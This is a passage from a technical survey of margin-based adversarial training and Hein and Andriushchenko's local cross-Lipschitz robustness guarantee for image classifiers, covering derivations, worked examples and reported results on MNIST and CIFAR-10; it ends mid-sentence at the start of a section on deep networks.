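The 2018 study also asked paid annotators to label digits that had been altered until the network was as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one. Annotators agreed with the wrong class for 2.5% of the images made against the ordinary LeNet-5, 19% of those made against the adversarially trained one and 82% of those made against the margin-maximised one. Most of the changes that made the margin-maximised network confidently wrong were therefore big enough to change which digit people saw. However, these images lie well beyond the decision boundary, so they provide little information about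 the shortest change needed to reach it.

### Elsayed and colleagues' loss

Elsayed and colleagues put the first-order estimate itself into the loss. For a target distance $\gamma$, the loss for one input and one rival is

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}\right),$$

and they combine the rivals by taking either the largest of these terms or their sum. With slopes of $(3,4)$, a margin of 2 and a target of 1 in the $l_2$ norm, the estimate is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. For a misclassified input with a margin of $-1$, the estimate is $-0.2$ and the loss rises to 1.2, so the same formula also corrects mistakes. Multiplying all logits by ten changes the penalised hinge loss but leaves this one as it was.

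They also apply the loss at hidden layers, replacing $x$ with the layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) and taking the gradient with respect to them. The earlier layers can stretch a small input change into a large one, so a distance at a hidden layer guarantees a distance in the input only if this stretching is limited. If the earlier layers stretch changes by a factor of at most $S$, an input is at least as far from the boundary as its hidden distance divided by $S$.

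Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The denominator is itself a derivative with respect to the input, so an exact calculation would involve second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by treating the gradient norm as a constant during backpropagation, and they report that their loss increases training time by 20% to 60%. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call the approach inaccurate, and "computationally prohibitive" because of the second derivatives. The objection about computation applies to an exact version of the method but not to the one Elsayed and colleagues ran.

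Holding the norm constant does change what the network learns. Consider a margin that is a straight line, $g(t) = a - bt$, with the input at $t=0$, $a=2$ and $b=4$. The distance to the boundary is $a/b = 0.5$, and there are two ways to increase it:

- Raising $a$ moves the boundary away at a rate of $1/b = 0.25$ per unit.
- Lowering $b$ moves it away at a rate of $a/b^2 = 0.125$ per unit.

If the norm is held constant, the calculation gives the right rate for $a$ but a rate of zero for $b$, because $b$ does not affect the margin at $t=0$. The update then raises the line without flattening it. Doubling both $a$ and $b$ only rescales the logits and leaves the boundary where it is, but it looks like progress under the simplified derivative, which includes only the benefit of the larger $a$.

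To test robustness, Elsayed and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount along the sign of the loss gradient, and a version that repeats this step. They computed the attacks both on the network being tested and on another network. Under attack, their networks outperformed networks trained with conventional losses by up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, both attacks rely on the loss gradient, so they can fail where it vanishes. Ding and colleagues later judged that first-order methods, including Yan, Guo and Zhang's *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019), had "not achieved strong robustness so far".

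### Training on a searched distance

The alternative is to search for a boundary point near each training image and increase the distance to that point. In Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the loss for a correctly classified image is $\max(0,\, d_{\max} - d(x))$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary and $d_{\max}$ is the distance beyond which the loss is zero. Misclassified images get an ordinary classification loss. The formula resembles Elsayed and colleagues' but uses the distance itself instead of the linearised estimate.

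The difficulty is that $d(x)$ is the result of a search, and the answer changes with the weights. Still, its derivative turns out to be simple. Let $\hat x$ be the nearest boundary point. If a small change to the weights raises the margin at $\hat x$ by some amount, the boundary retreats by that amount divided by the steepness of the margin there:

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\hat x)}{\|\nabla_x\, g(\hat x)\|_q}.$$

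Ding and colleagues proved that the derivative of the distance is proportional to the derivative of the loss at $\hat x$ when the functions involved are smooth. Xu and colleagues derived the closed form for all the $l_p$ norms, including $l_\infty$. In the straight-line example, $\hat x$ is at $t=0.5$, where raising $b$ by 1 lowers the margin by 0.5. Dividing by the slope of 4 gives 0.125, the correct rate.

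Elsayed and colleagues' simplified derivative has this form but uses $x$ where the correct one uses $\hat x$. The margin is zero at $\hat x$, which lies on the boundary, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it and no longer counts as progress. Using $\hat x$ therefore improves the distance estimate and also corrects the direction in which training moves the weights.

MMA training approximates $\hat x$ by first running projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps along the loss gradient and projects back into a ball of fixed radius after each one. It then uses bisection to find a point where the decision changes on the line from the image through the PGD result. The distance to this point sets the starting radius for the next round of training. The point may not be the nearest one on the decision boundary, so the loss uses an upper bound on the distance. For stability,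 the search replaces the strongest rival's score with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all rival scores. This value is never lower than the strongest rival's score, so the boundary it defines is never farther from the image than the real one.

Ding and colleagues use the same theory to explain a weakness of adversarial training with a fixed radius. If the radius is smaller than an image's distance to the boundary, lowering the worst loss within it raises a lower bound on that distance. If the radius is larger, lowering the loss raises only an upper bound, so the boundary may move closer. In their test on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, a 1,000-step attack found a change shorter than 0.05 for 37.8% of the images after adversarial training with an $l_2$ radius of 2.5, and for 20.4% after MMA training.

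Xu and colleagues measured the same effect directly. They applied one step of adversarial training to two partly trained networks and used the closed form to calculate how fast the boundary was moving relative to each image. In both networks, the boundary was moving towards about 29% of the images that were less than 8/255 from it in the $l_\infty$ norm, even though the update used those images.

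Training on a distance found by search can make later searches less effective. When Ding and colleagues trained only on the boundary points, the loss became very flat around the images, and PGD had more trouble finding good boundary points for the next update. They added a loss on the unaltered images to make the loss surface steeper again. The first-order loss can cause a similar failure, but here training repeatedly searches for the boundary, so it may find and correct a drop near an image.

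On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 attacks, including perturbations computed against other networks. The first two rows of the table give results for adversarial training with a fixed $l_\infty$ radius. TRADES is a variant that balances accuracy against robustness using a separate loss term for each.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
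|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

Fixed-radius training fell to chance level at 24/255, while MMA training still worked with an even larger cap because each image has its own radius. MMA training is therefore easier to use when the right radius is unknown. But at 8/255 it was only 0.7 points ahead of fixed-radius training and nearly six points behind TRADES, so targeting the distance directly did not clearly give the best robustness at a chosen radius.

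Xu and colleagues' method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives priority to the images nearest the boundary. For a correctly classified image at distance $R$, the cost is

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{if } R < r_0, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The loss falls more steeply at small distances, so the same gain in distance reduces it more for a vulnerable image than for a safer one. DyART finds boundary points with the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly steps to the linearised boundary while staying close to the original image. A full search against every rival class would be too slow for training, so DyART also uses a smoothed boundary like MMA's, with a parameter that controls how closely it follows the real boundary.

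### Adding DyART's components one at a time

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which of the several differences between DyART and Elsayed and colleagues' method matter. They trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, starting from a reduced version of Elsayed and colleagues' loss that used only the highest-scoring rival class and ignored margins at hidden layers. They then added a burn-in period of ordinary training, DyART's exponential cost function, distances found by FAB and the smoothed boundary. They left out the synthetic images and weight averaging that had helped the original DyART.

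They attacked each network within an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255. APGD-CE is an improved form of PGD that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack combines it with three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table shows the version of each method that did best against APGD-CE. The factor $\lambda$ weights the distance term relative to the classification loss.

| Training method | Unaltered test images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
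|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda=25$ | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda=1000$ | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
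| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The best first-order method looks far more robust than DyART under APGD-CE alone, but less robust under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's 0.13% is an upper bound on the first-order network's robust accuracy, so the 49.26% under APGD-CE reflected a failure of the attack. A plausible cause is the simplified derivative, which favours larger logits. Large logit margins shrink the cross-entropy gradient that APGD-CE needs, and the effect should be strongest when the distance term has a large weight. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two attacks nearly agree for DyART, as one would expect if the boundary has really moved.

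Brooks and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their APGD-CE results that burn-in and the exponential cost are very beneficial, but the AutoAttack results don't support this. Even under APGD-CE, the exponential cost made no improvement at a weight of $\lambda=25$, and robustness jumped only when the weight was raised to 1,000. They tried no weight above 25 with the original hinge-shaped loss, so the gain may be due to the weight rather than the shape of the cost. With the settings they took from DyART, $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$, the exponential is almost a straight line, with a slope at distance zero only about 1.2 times its slope at the cut-off.

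Their most important conclusion is that an accurate derivative of the distance matters more than an accurate distance. Replacing the first-order estimate with FAB's distance did not help on its own, and only full DyART, which also uses the closed-form derivative, withstood AutoAttack. This conclusion fits the mathematics, but the experiment supports it by elimination, because full DyART combines the derivative with every other component and no run added the derivative to the hinge-shaped loss without the other components. The training settings also mattered a great deal. A second DyART network, chosen for its accuracy on unaltered images, scored 84.89% on those images and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

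## The guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko

The slopes of a network at a single input cannot guarantee any minimum distance to the decision boundary, because the margin may become much steeper a short distance away. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore bound the slopes everywhere in a ball around the input. Their guarantee holds for any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable, meaning that the slopes change without jumps. The hard part in practice is computing the bound on the slopes, which has to be done separately for each type of classifier.

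### The theorem

For a rival class $j$, let

$$L_j(R) = \max_{\|y-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q$$

be the steepest slope of the margin function anywhere within distance $R$ of the input. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. Hein and Andriushchenko's name for $L_j(R)$ is the local cross-Lipschitz constant, "local" because it covers only a ball and "cross" because it concerns the difference between two classes' scores. Their Theorem 2.1 states that no change shorter than

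$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\; R \right\}$$

alters the decision, so $\alpha \le d(x)$.

Since $x$ lies in the ball, $L_j(R)$ is at least the gradient norm at $x$. The guarantee therefore never exceeds the first-order estimate.

### The proof

Suppose that a change $\delta$ makes the score of rival class $j$ at least as high as that of the predicted class, so that $g_j(x+\delta) \le 0$. We want a lower bound on the length of $\delta$.

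The margin at the altered input equals the original margin plus everything gained or lost on the straight path between the two points:

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta),\, \delta \rangle\, dt.$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the altered input. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it is an exact equation. The left side is at most zero, so the losses along the path must at least cancel the original margin:

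$$g_j(x) \le -\int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta),\, \delta \rangle\, dt.$$

Hölder's inequality limits the loss at each point of the path to the length of $\delta$ times the dual norm of the gradient there. This gives

$$g_j(x) \le \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_q\, dt.$$

The remaining integral is the average steepness along the path. It still depends on the unknown $\delta$, so the next step replaces it with a number that does not. Choose a radius $R$ and suppose that $\|\delta\|_p \le R$. The whole path then lies in the ball of radius $R$, where no gradient has a dual norm above $L_j(R)$. The average cannot exceed $L_j(R)$ either, so

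$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)}.$$

A change longer than $R$ might meet steeper slopes outside the ball, and this inequality may fail for it. But such a change has length greater than $R$ by definition. In both cases

$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \min\left\{\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\; R\right\}.$$

An attacker may aim for any rival class, so the guarantee takes the smallest of these values over all $j$. The argument works for every $R$, so we can pick the radius that gives the largest guarantee.

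Weng and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that starts from the Lipschitz property. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, its graph near $x$ stays inside a double cone with its tip at the margin at $x$ and sides of slope $\pm L$. The lower side reaches zero at distance $g_j(x)/L$, so the margin cannot reach zero any closer to $x$.

The guarantee can be improved slightly when inputs must be valid images. Every point on the straight line between two valid images is also a valid image, so the maximum in $L_j(R)$ need only cover the part of the ball where all pixels are between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko mention this option. Leaving out the rest of the ball can only lower $L_j(R)$ and raise the guarantee.

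### A worked example

The first curved example from the discussion of the first-order estimate was $g(t) = 4-(1+t)^2$, with the input at $t=0$. The margin there is 3, and the estimated distance of 1.5 is larger than the true distance of 1. The slope at $t$ is $-2(1+t)$, so the steepest slope within distance $R$ has size $2(1+R)$. The table shows the resulting guarantee for several values of $R$.

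| Radius $R$ | Steepest slope in the ball | Margin divided by this slope | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.36 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.823 | 3.646 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row shows why the theorem needs the cap at $R$. With a radius of 0.1, the fraction is 1.36, which is larger than the true distance, because it ignores the steeper slopes beyond 0.1. The cap cuts the result to 0.1, which is valid but small. As $R$ grows, the cap rises and the fraction falls, so the best radius is where they meet:

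$$\frac{3}{2(1+R)} = R, \qquad 2R^2 + 2R - 3 = 0, \qquad R = \frac{\sqrt{7}-1}{2} \approx 0.823.$$

The tightness ratio is 0.823. A bound on the slope over the whole line would give a guaranteed radius of zero, because the margin of 3 would be divided by a slope that grows without limit.

The loss from 1 to 0.823 comes from a single step of the proof, where the steepest slope in the ball replaces the average slope along the path. On the way from 0 to the boundary at 1, the slope rises steadily from 2 to 4 and averages 3, and a margin of 3 divided by 3 is exactly 1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, restates the theorem for two classes and the $l_\infty$ norm in a form that avoids this loss in the example. In place of the steepest slope, it uses the largest value of

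$$\frac{|g(y)-g(x)|}{\|y-x\|_\infty}$$

over all points $y$ in the ball, which is the largest average rate of change between $x$ and any other point. For the example this is $2+R$, and solving $3/(2+R)=R$ gives $R=1$, the true distance. The textbook version is never worse than the original, since an average slope cannot exceed the steepest one. However, it still requires a maximum over the whole ball, and the textbook warns that the computation is "potentially prohibitive".

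The original theorem does not cover the third margin because it has a corner, but Weng and colleagues' extension to ReLU networks does.

| Margin function | First-order estimate | Guarantee | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4-(1+t)^2$ | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| $e^{-t}-e^{-3}$ | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3 |
| $1-\max(0,\,t-1)$ | infinite | 1 | 2 |
| $1-0.1u-v^2$ | 10 | 0.71 | just under 1 |

For the flat margin in the third row, the estimate is infinite and the guarantee is half the true distance. In the fourth row, the margin has no slope at the input in the direction of the nearest boundary. The ball includes that direction, so the guarantee accounts for the slopes that develop there.

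The guarantee is weakest in the second row. This margin flattens as it falls towards the boundary, but it is steep on the other side of the input, where $t$ is negative and the margin rises away from the boundary. The ball extends equally far in both directions, so its steepest slope is on the side with no boundary. That slope lowers the guarantee to less than a fifth of the true distance, even though an attacker gains nothing by moving in that direction.

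### A bound, not a linear approximation

The proof of this guarantee never replaces the network with a linear function. Its integral is exact, and the two inequalities after it can only make the guaranteed distance smaller. Some later papers nevertheless group the result with the first-order estimate. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) cites it among "suggestions for linear approximation of the distance", and Elsayed and colleagues describe it as a linearisation similar to their own.

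The guarantee is probably confused with the first-order estimate because the two coincide for linear classifiers and because the 2017 paper also contains an attack that linearises the scores. Hein and Andriushchenko used this attack to find upper bounds to compare with their guarantees. Experiments showing that the first-order estimate is too large or too small on some network are not evidence against the theorem, because the guarantee cannot overestimate the distance if the bound on the slopes is valid.

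A reviewer for the NIPS conference, where Hein and Andriushchenko published the paper, found the proof correct. But the reviewer had found adversarial examples even where the norm of the gradient was small, and asked whether distance in a $p$-norm fails to match what people see as similar. That may be the explanation, but the theorem also allows for a simpler one. It requires small slopes throughout the ball, and the function can drop steeply near an input where the gradient is small. The margin also matters, because with a slope of 0.1 everywhere, an input with a margin of 0.01 could still be only 0.1 from the boundary.

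### Local and global slope bounds

Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested limiting a network's Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Such a global constant also gives a valid guarantee, and a simpler one. If $L_j$ bounds the slope everywhere, the guaranteed distance is the smallest value of $g_j(x)/L_j$, with no cap set by the radius of a ball. The constants need to be calculated only once for all inputs.

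Hein and Andriushchenko object that a global constant is poorly suited to an ideal robust classifier, whose scores would be nearly constant across the region of each class and change sharply between regions. The global constant depends only on the sharp changes. For example, suppose the margin stays at 1 up to a distance of 1 from the input and then drops with a slope of 100, so the boundary is at distance 1.01. The global constant guarantees a distance of only 0.01, while the local version guarantees 1 because the margin is flat up to that distance.

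Using the difference between two scores is a second improvement. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_q \le \|\nabla f_c(y)\|_q + \|\nabla f_j(y)\|_q,$$

so small slopes for each score imply a small slope for the margin. The reverse is not true, because two steep scores can rise together and leave the margin flat.

The gap between local and global bounds tends to widen in deeper networks. Multiplying the bounds for a network's layers gives a simple bound on its global constant, but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes that its own such bound grows exponentially with depth. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compares local and global bounds for several networks, using one example image for each. On an MNIST network, the local bound guaranteed an $l_2$ distance of 0.052, about a hundred times the 0.00051 guaranteed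 by the global bound. On a CIFAR-10 network, the local bound guaranteed 0.0042 and the global bound 0.00039.

### The slope bound for one hidden layer

To use the theorem, one needs $L_j(R)$ or something larger. A larger value only reduces the guarantee, while a smaller one would invalidate it. Hein and Andriushchenko derive a formula, their Proposition 2.2, for the $l_2$ norm and networks with one hidden layer of $U$ units. Without the constant terms, which they omit for simplicity, the score of class $j$ is

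$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^U w_{jr}\,\sigma(\langle u_r, x\rangle),$$

where $u_r$ holds the input weights of unit $r$, $w_{jr}$ is the weight from that unit to class $j$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function.

Instead of the ReLU, which has a corner at zero, they use a smooth version called softplus:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{a}\log(1+e^{az}), \qquad \sigma'(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-az}}.$$

As $a$ grows, this function approaches $\max(0,z)$. Its slope $\sigma'$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with $z$. The derivation depends on both properties of the slope.

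Write $v_r = w_{cr}-w_{jr}$ for the effect of unit $r$ on the margin. The margin's gradient at a point $y$ is the sum of the vectors $v_r\,\sigma'(\langle u_r,y\rangle)\,u_r$. Multiplying out its squared length gives one term for each pair of units:

$$\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m=1}^U \beta_{rm}\;\sigma'(\langle u_r,y\rangle)\;\sigma'(\langle u_m,y\rangle), \qquad \beta_{rm} = v_r v_m \langle u_r,u_m\rangle.$$

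The numbers $\beta_{rm}$ depend only on the weights. The input enters only through the slopes $\sigma'$, and these are easy to bound. When $y$ moves by at most $R$, the value $\langle u_r,y\rangle$ can change by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$. Since $\sigma'$ is increasing, the slope of unit $r$ stays between

$$s_r^- = \sigma'(\langle u_r,x\rangle - R\|u_r\|_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_r^+ = \sigma'(\langle u_r,x\rangle + R\|u_r\|_2).$$

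A pair with positive $\beta_{rm}$ contributes most when both slopes are as large as possible, and a pair with negative $\beta_{rm}$ subtracts least when both are as small as possible. Therefore

$$L_j(R) \le \left[\sum_{r,m=1}^U \max\{\beta_{rm},0\}\,s_r^+ s_m^+ + \min\{\beta_{rm},0\}\,s_r^- s_m^-\right]^{1/2}.$$

At $R=0$ the upper and lower slopes are equal, and the formula gives the exact gradient norm at $x$. The bound grows with $R$ because a larger ball widens the range of every slope. The fraction in the theorem therefore decreases with $R$, and a binary search can find the radius at which it equals $R$. (The paper's description of the bound itself as decreasing in $R$ seems to be a slip.)

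The formula is usually larger than the true maximum because it chooses the worst slopes for each pair separately. The same unit can have its largest slope in one pair and its smallest in another, which no single input could produce. Two identical units with opposite effects on the margin make this visible. Let both have input weight 1, let $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-1$, and place the input where both units receive zero. Their contributions cancel at every input, so together they add nothing to the gradient. With $a=10$ and $R=0.1$, the slopes range from 0.27 to 0.73, and the formula gives

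$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.731^2 - 2 \times 0.269^2} \approx 0.96.$$

The bound on the slope is therefore 0.96, although the true slope is zero. Trained networks don't usually contain exact duplicates, but their units often partly cancel each other, and the formula loses some of this cancellation as the ball grows.

### Gaussian kernels

The paper also applies the theorem to kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that includes the support vector machine. These score an input by its similarity to the $n$ training points $x_r$:

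$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^n \alpha_{jr}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_r\|_2^2}.$$

The squared gradient norm is again a sum over pairs, this time of training points. Each term contains an inner product and two exponentials, and Hein and Andriushchenko bound each of these separately over the ball. They call the result "not very tight" and the term-by-term approach "quite pessimistic". The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, since the 60,000 training images of MNIST form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, so they computed it only for the settings with the best test error.

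On MNIST, the guarantees were far below the distances found by attack. The table gives average $l_2$ distances over the test images, and its last column is the average guarantee divided by the average upper bound.

| Training of the kernel classifier | Test error | Guarantee | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 | 0.015 |
| Standard regularisation | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 | 0.030 |
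| Cross-Lipschitz regularisation | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 | 0.014 |

The upper bounds are between 33 and 69 times the guarantees. Compared with standard regularisation, the paper's own training method, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, increased the average upper bound by 63% but reduced the average guarantee by 22%, so the two measures rank the classifiers differently. The gaps between the bounds and the guarantees are wide enough that either ranking of the true distances is possible.

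### Why depth is a problem

The theorem applies to smooth networks of any depth, but extending the formula for the slopes to more hidden layers takes much more computation. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that with more layers one has to treat almost every path through the network separately. In a network with one hidden layer, an input coordinate affects a score through $U$ paths, one for each hidden unit. With two hidden layers of $U$ units each, there are $U^2$ paths. The squared gradient norm contains a term for each pair of paths, so the second layer raises the number of terms from $U^2$ to $U^4$. For $U=1{,}024$, this is an increase from about a million to about a trillion.

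The ranges of the slopes are also harder to find. A first-layer unit receives a value that is linear in the input, so the size of its weight vector gives the value's exact range over the ball. A second-layer unit receives a sum of curved functions. The range of that sum has to be bounded first, and any looseness in that bound loosens the bounds on the slopes. Weng and colleagues likewise say that a closed formula is hard to derive for more than one hidden layer. Their CLEVER score samples gradients instead, but it provides no guarantee.

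### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

The theorem also suggests how to train a network for larger guarantees: make the margins large and the slopes of the margins small. The usual cross-entropy loss already does the first. For an input with correct class $y$ it equals

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{f_k(x)-f_y(x)}\Bigr),$$

which falls as the correct class's lead over each rival grows. So Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty for the second.

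Penalising $L_j(R)$ itself would require a maximum over a ball around every training image at every step of training. They use the gradients at the training images as a substitute, which gives the Cross-Lipschitz regularisation functional

$$\Omega(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Omega_i, \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^K\sum_{k=1}^K \|\nabla (f_j-f_k)(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is the penalty for training image $x_i$, averaged over all pairs of classes. Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(f)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

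The double sum looks as though it needs a separate calculation for each pair of classes, but it simplifies. If $\bar\nabla(x_i)$ is the average of the $K$ class gradients at $x_i$, then

$$\Omega_i = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K \|\nabla f_j(x_i) - \bar\nabla(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

The penalty is therefore twice the variance of the class gradients, and $K$ gradients per image are enough to compute it. It is zero when all the scores have the same gradient, however large. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the penalty nor the cross-entropy loss, but it would change a penalty on each score's own gradient.

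Replacing the ball with a single point has the same weakness as training on the first-order estimate, but here the trained network can be checked independently with the theorem. The guarantee depends on slopes throughout the ball, so it holds for any training method, and steep drops near an image reduce the guarantee.

Dividing all logits by ten also reduces $\Omega$, by a factor of 100, without making the network more robust. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this because correctly classified images need large margins to have a low loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between this loss and $\Omega$.

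Penalising input gradients was not new. The reviewer pointed to double backpropagation, a method from 1992, and the published paper acknowledges earlier work of this kind. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compares the Cross-Lipschitz penalty with a penalty on the gradient of the training loss. The cross-entropy gradient is

$$\sum_{k\neq y} p_k(x)\,\bigl(\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_y(x)\bigr),$$

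where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. It involves only differences from the correct class, and each counts in proportion to the rival's probability. A penalty on this gradient therefore acts mainly on images near the boundary, where a rival has a substantial probability.

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty weights all pairs of classes equally, whether or not the network is confident about an image. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs of different classes, and only 18 of them involve the class predicted for a given image. The other 72 have no direct effect on that image's guarantee. Penalizing them may still help, since it makes the scores vary less overall, but it also restricts the network in ways the theorem does not require.

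The differences between such methods are smaller with two classes. *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020) finds that, in this case, penalties on the loss gradient, curvature and cross-Lipschitz terms all favour small local cross-Lipschitz constants.

### Results with one hidden layer

For their main experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units ($a=10$). They compared Cross-Lipschitz regularisation with two standard methods: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They measured the guarantee and an upper bound from their linearised attack.

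The first comparison is between local and global slope bounds. Softplus never has a slope above 1, so a global bound for these networks is

$$\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_2 \le \|w_c-w_j\|_2\,\|U\|_{2,2},$$

where $\|U\|_{2,2}$ is the most that the matrix of input weights can stretch any vector. The table gives the guarantee from this bound divided by the guarantee from Proposition 2.2, averaged over the test images.

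| Regularisation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was larger than the global one in every setting, and at the smallest ratio, 0.13, it was nearly eight times as large. This was not certain in advance, because both calculations only bound the steepest slope from above. For a wide ball, the pairwise formula can exceed the global one, even though the true steepest slope in the ball can't exceed the steepest slope anywhere.

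On MNIST, the local bound made the most difference for networks trained with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, where the ratio was 0.21, compared with 0.69 without regularisation. One would expect this, because the penalty flattens the margins near the data but does not prevent them from being steep elsewhere. A user who checked such a network with the global bound would miss most of its guaranteed robustness. The ratios do not measure how close the local guarantee is to the true distance.

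Hein and Andriushchenko plot the average guarantees and upper bounds and comment that the two are "not too far away". The guarantees were higher for neural networks than for kernel methods, which they attribute to the looseness of the kernel bound. They give no tightness ratio for individual images. Their upper bounds come from an attack that searches along directions based on the gradients at the original image, so the guarantees may be closer to the true distance than they appear in the plots.

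On MNIST, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation clearly improved both the guarantees and the upper bounds, with competitive or better test error. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed an $l_2$ change of 1.2 against the network with weight decay, 1.1 against the one with dropout and 2.6 against the one with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. The altered image is still clearly a 1 in the first two cases, but in the third it lies between a 1 and an 8, so classifying it as an 8 is reasonable. Adversarial training also raised both the guarantees and the upper bounds. Training on slightly rotated and cropped digits did not, which surprised Hein and Andriushchenko.

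On CIFAR-10, with rotated, cropped and otherwise varied training images, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty did well on test error and upper bounds, but its guarantees were not significantly better than those of the other methods. Hein and Andriushchenko suggest that the network was too simple for the task and that its poor overall performance may have hidden any benefit. Adversarial training again improved both the upper bounds and the guarantees.

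No method was clearly best on the third dataset either, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. Hein and Andriushchenko report that the Cross-Lipschitz penalty increased the upper bounds relative to weight decay, while dropout had similar upper bounds and a significantly lower test error. The guarantees were slightly better for weight decay and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty than for dropout. The evidence that the penalty increases guarantees therefore comes mainly from MNIST. The conference reviewer considered the experiments the paper's weak point because they used very simple models on small datasets.

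### Results with deeper networks

The penalty itself needs only gradients at the training images, so it works for networks of any depth. Hein and Andriushchenko tested it on CIFAR-10 using residual networks with 32 trainable layers, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. With the penalty, the average upper bounds were two to three times those for weight decay and dropout, with or without varied training images, but the test error was slightly higher. Training took ten times as long because computing the penalty's gradient requires differentiating the network twice. Elsayed and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to problems as large as ImageNet.

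No guaranteed lower bound was available for the residual networks, so their improvement was measured only with an attack. The penalty shrinks the gradients at the data, which the attack uses to choose its direction. Part of the increase could therefore reflect a less effective attack rather than greater robustness, as happened later with networks trained on the first-order estimate.

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) later used the Cross-Lipschitz penalty as a baseline for Cross-Hölder regularisation, a related method that penalises second derivatives with respect to the input. For each network it reported the lower of the accuracies under two attacks. On MNIST, both penalties and adversarial training were effective against changes of size up to 4.0, and beyond that the second-order penalty did better than the Cross-Lipschitz one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing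 images, the second-order penalty again beat the Cross-Lipschitz one, but adversarial training beat the second-order penalty up to size 4.0. Penalising second derivatives discourages the slopes from changing near the data, which penalising only the slopes at the data points does not do.

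## Guarantees for deep networks

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem needs an upper bound on the slope of the margin function in a ball, but their formula for this bound is practical only for networks with one hidden layer. Some later methods bound the slope of an existing deep network in other ways, and others bound the margin without using slopes.

A network with two input coordinates and two hidden ReLU units is small enough to try these methods by hand. Its margin function is

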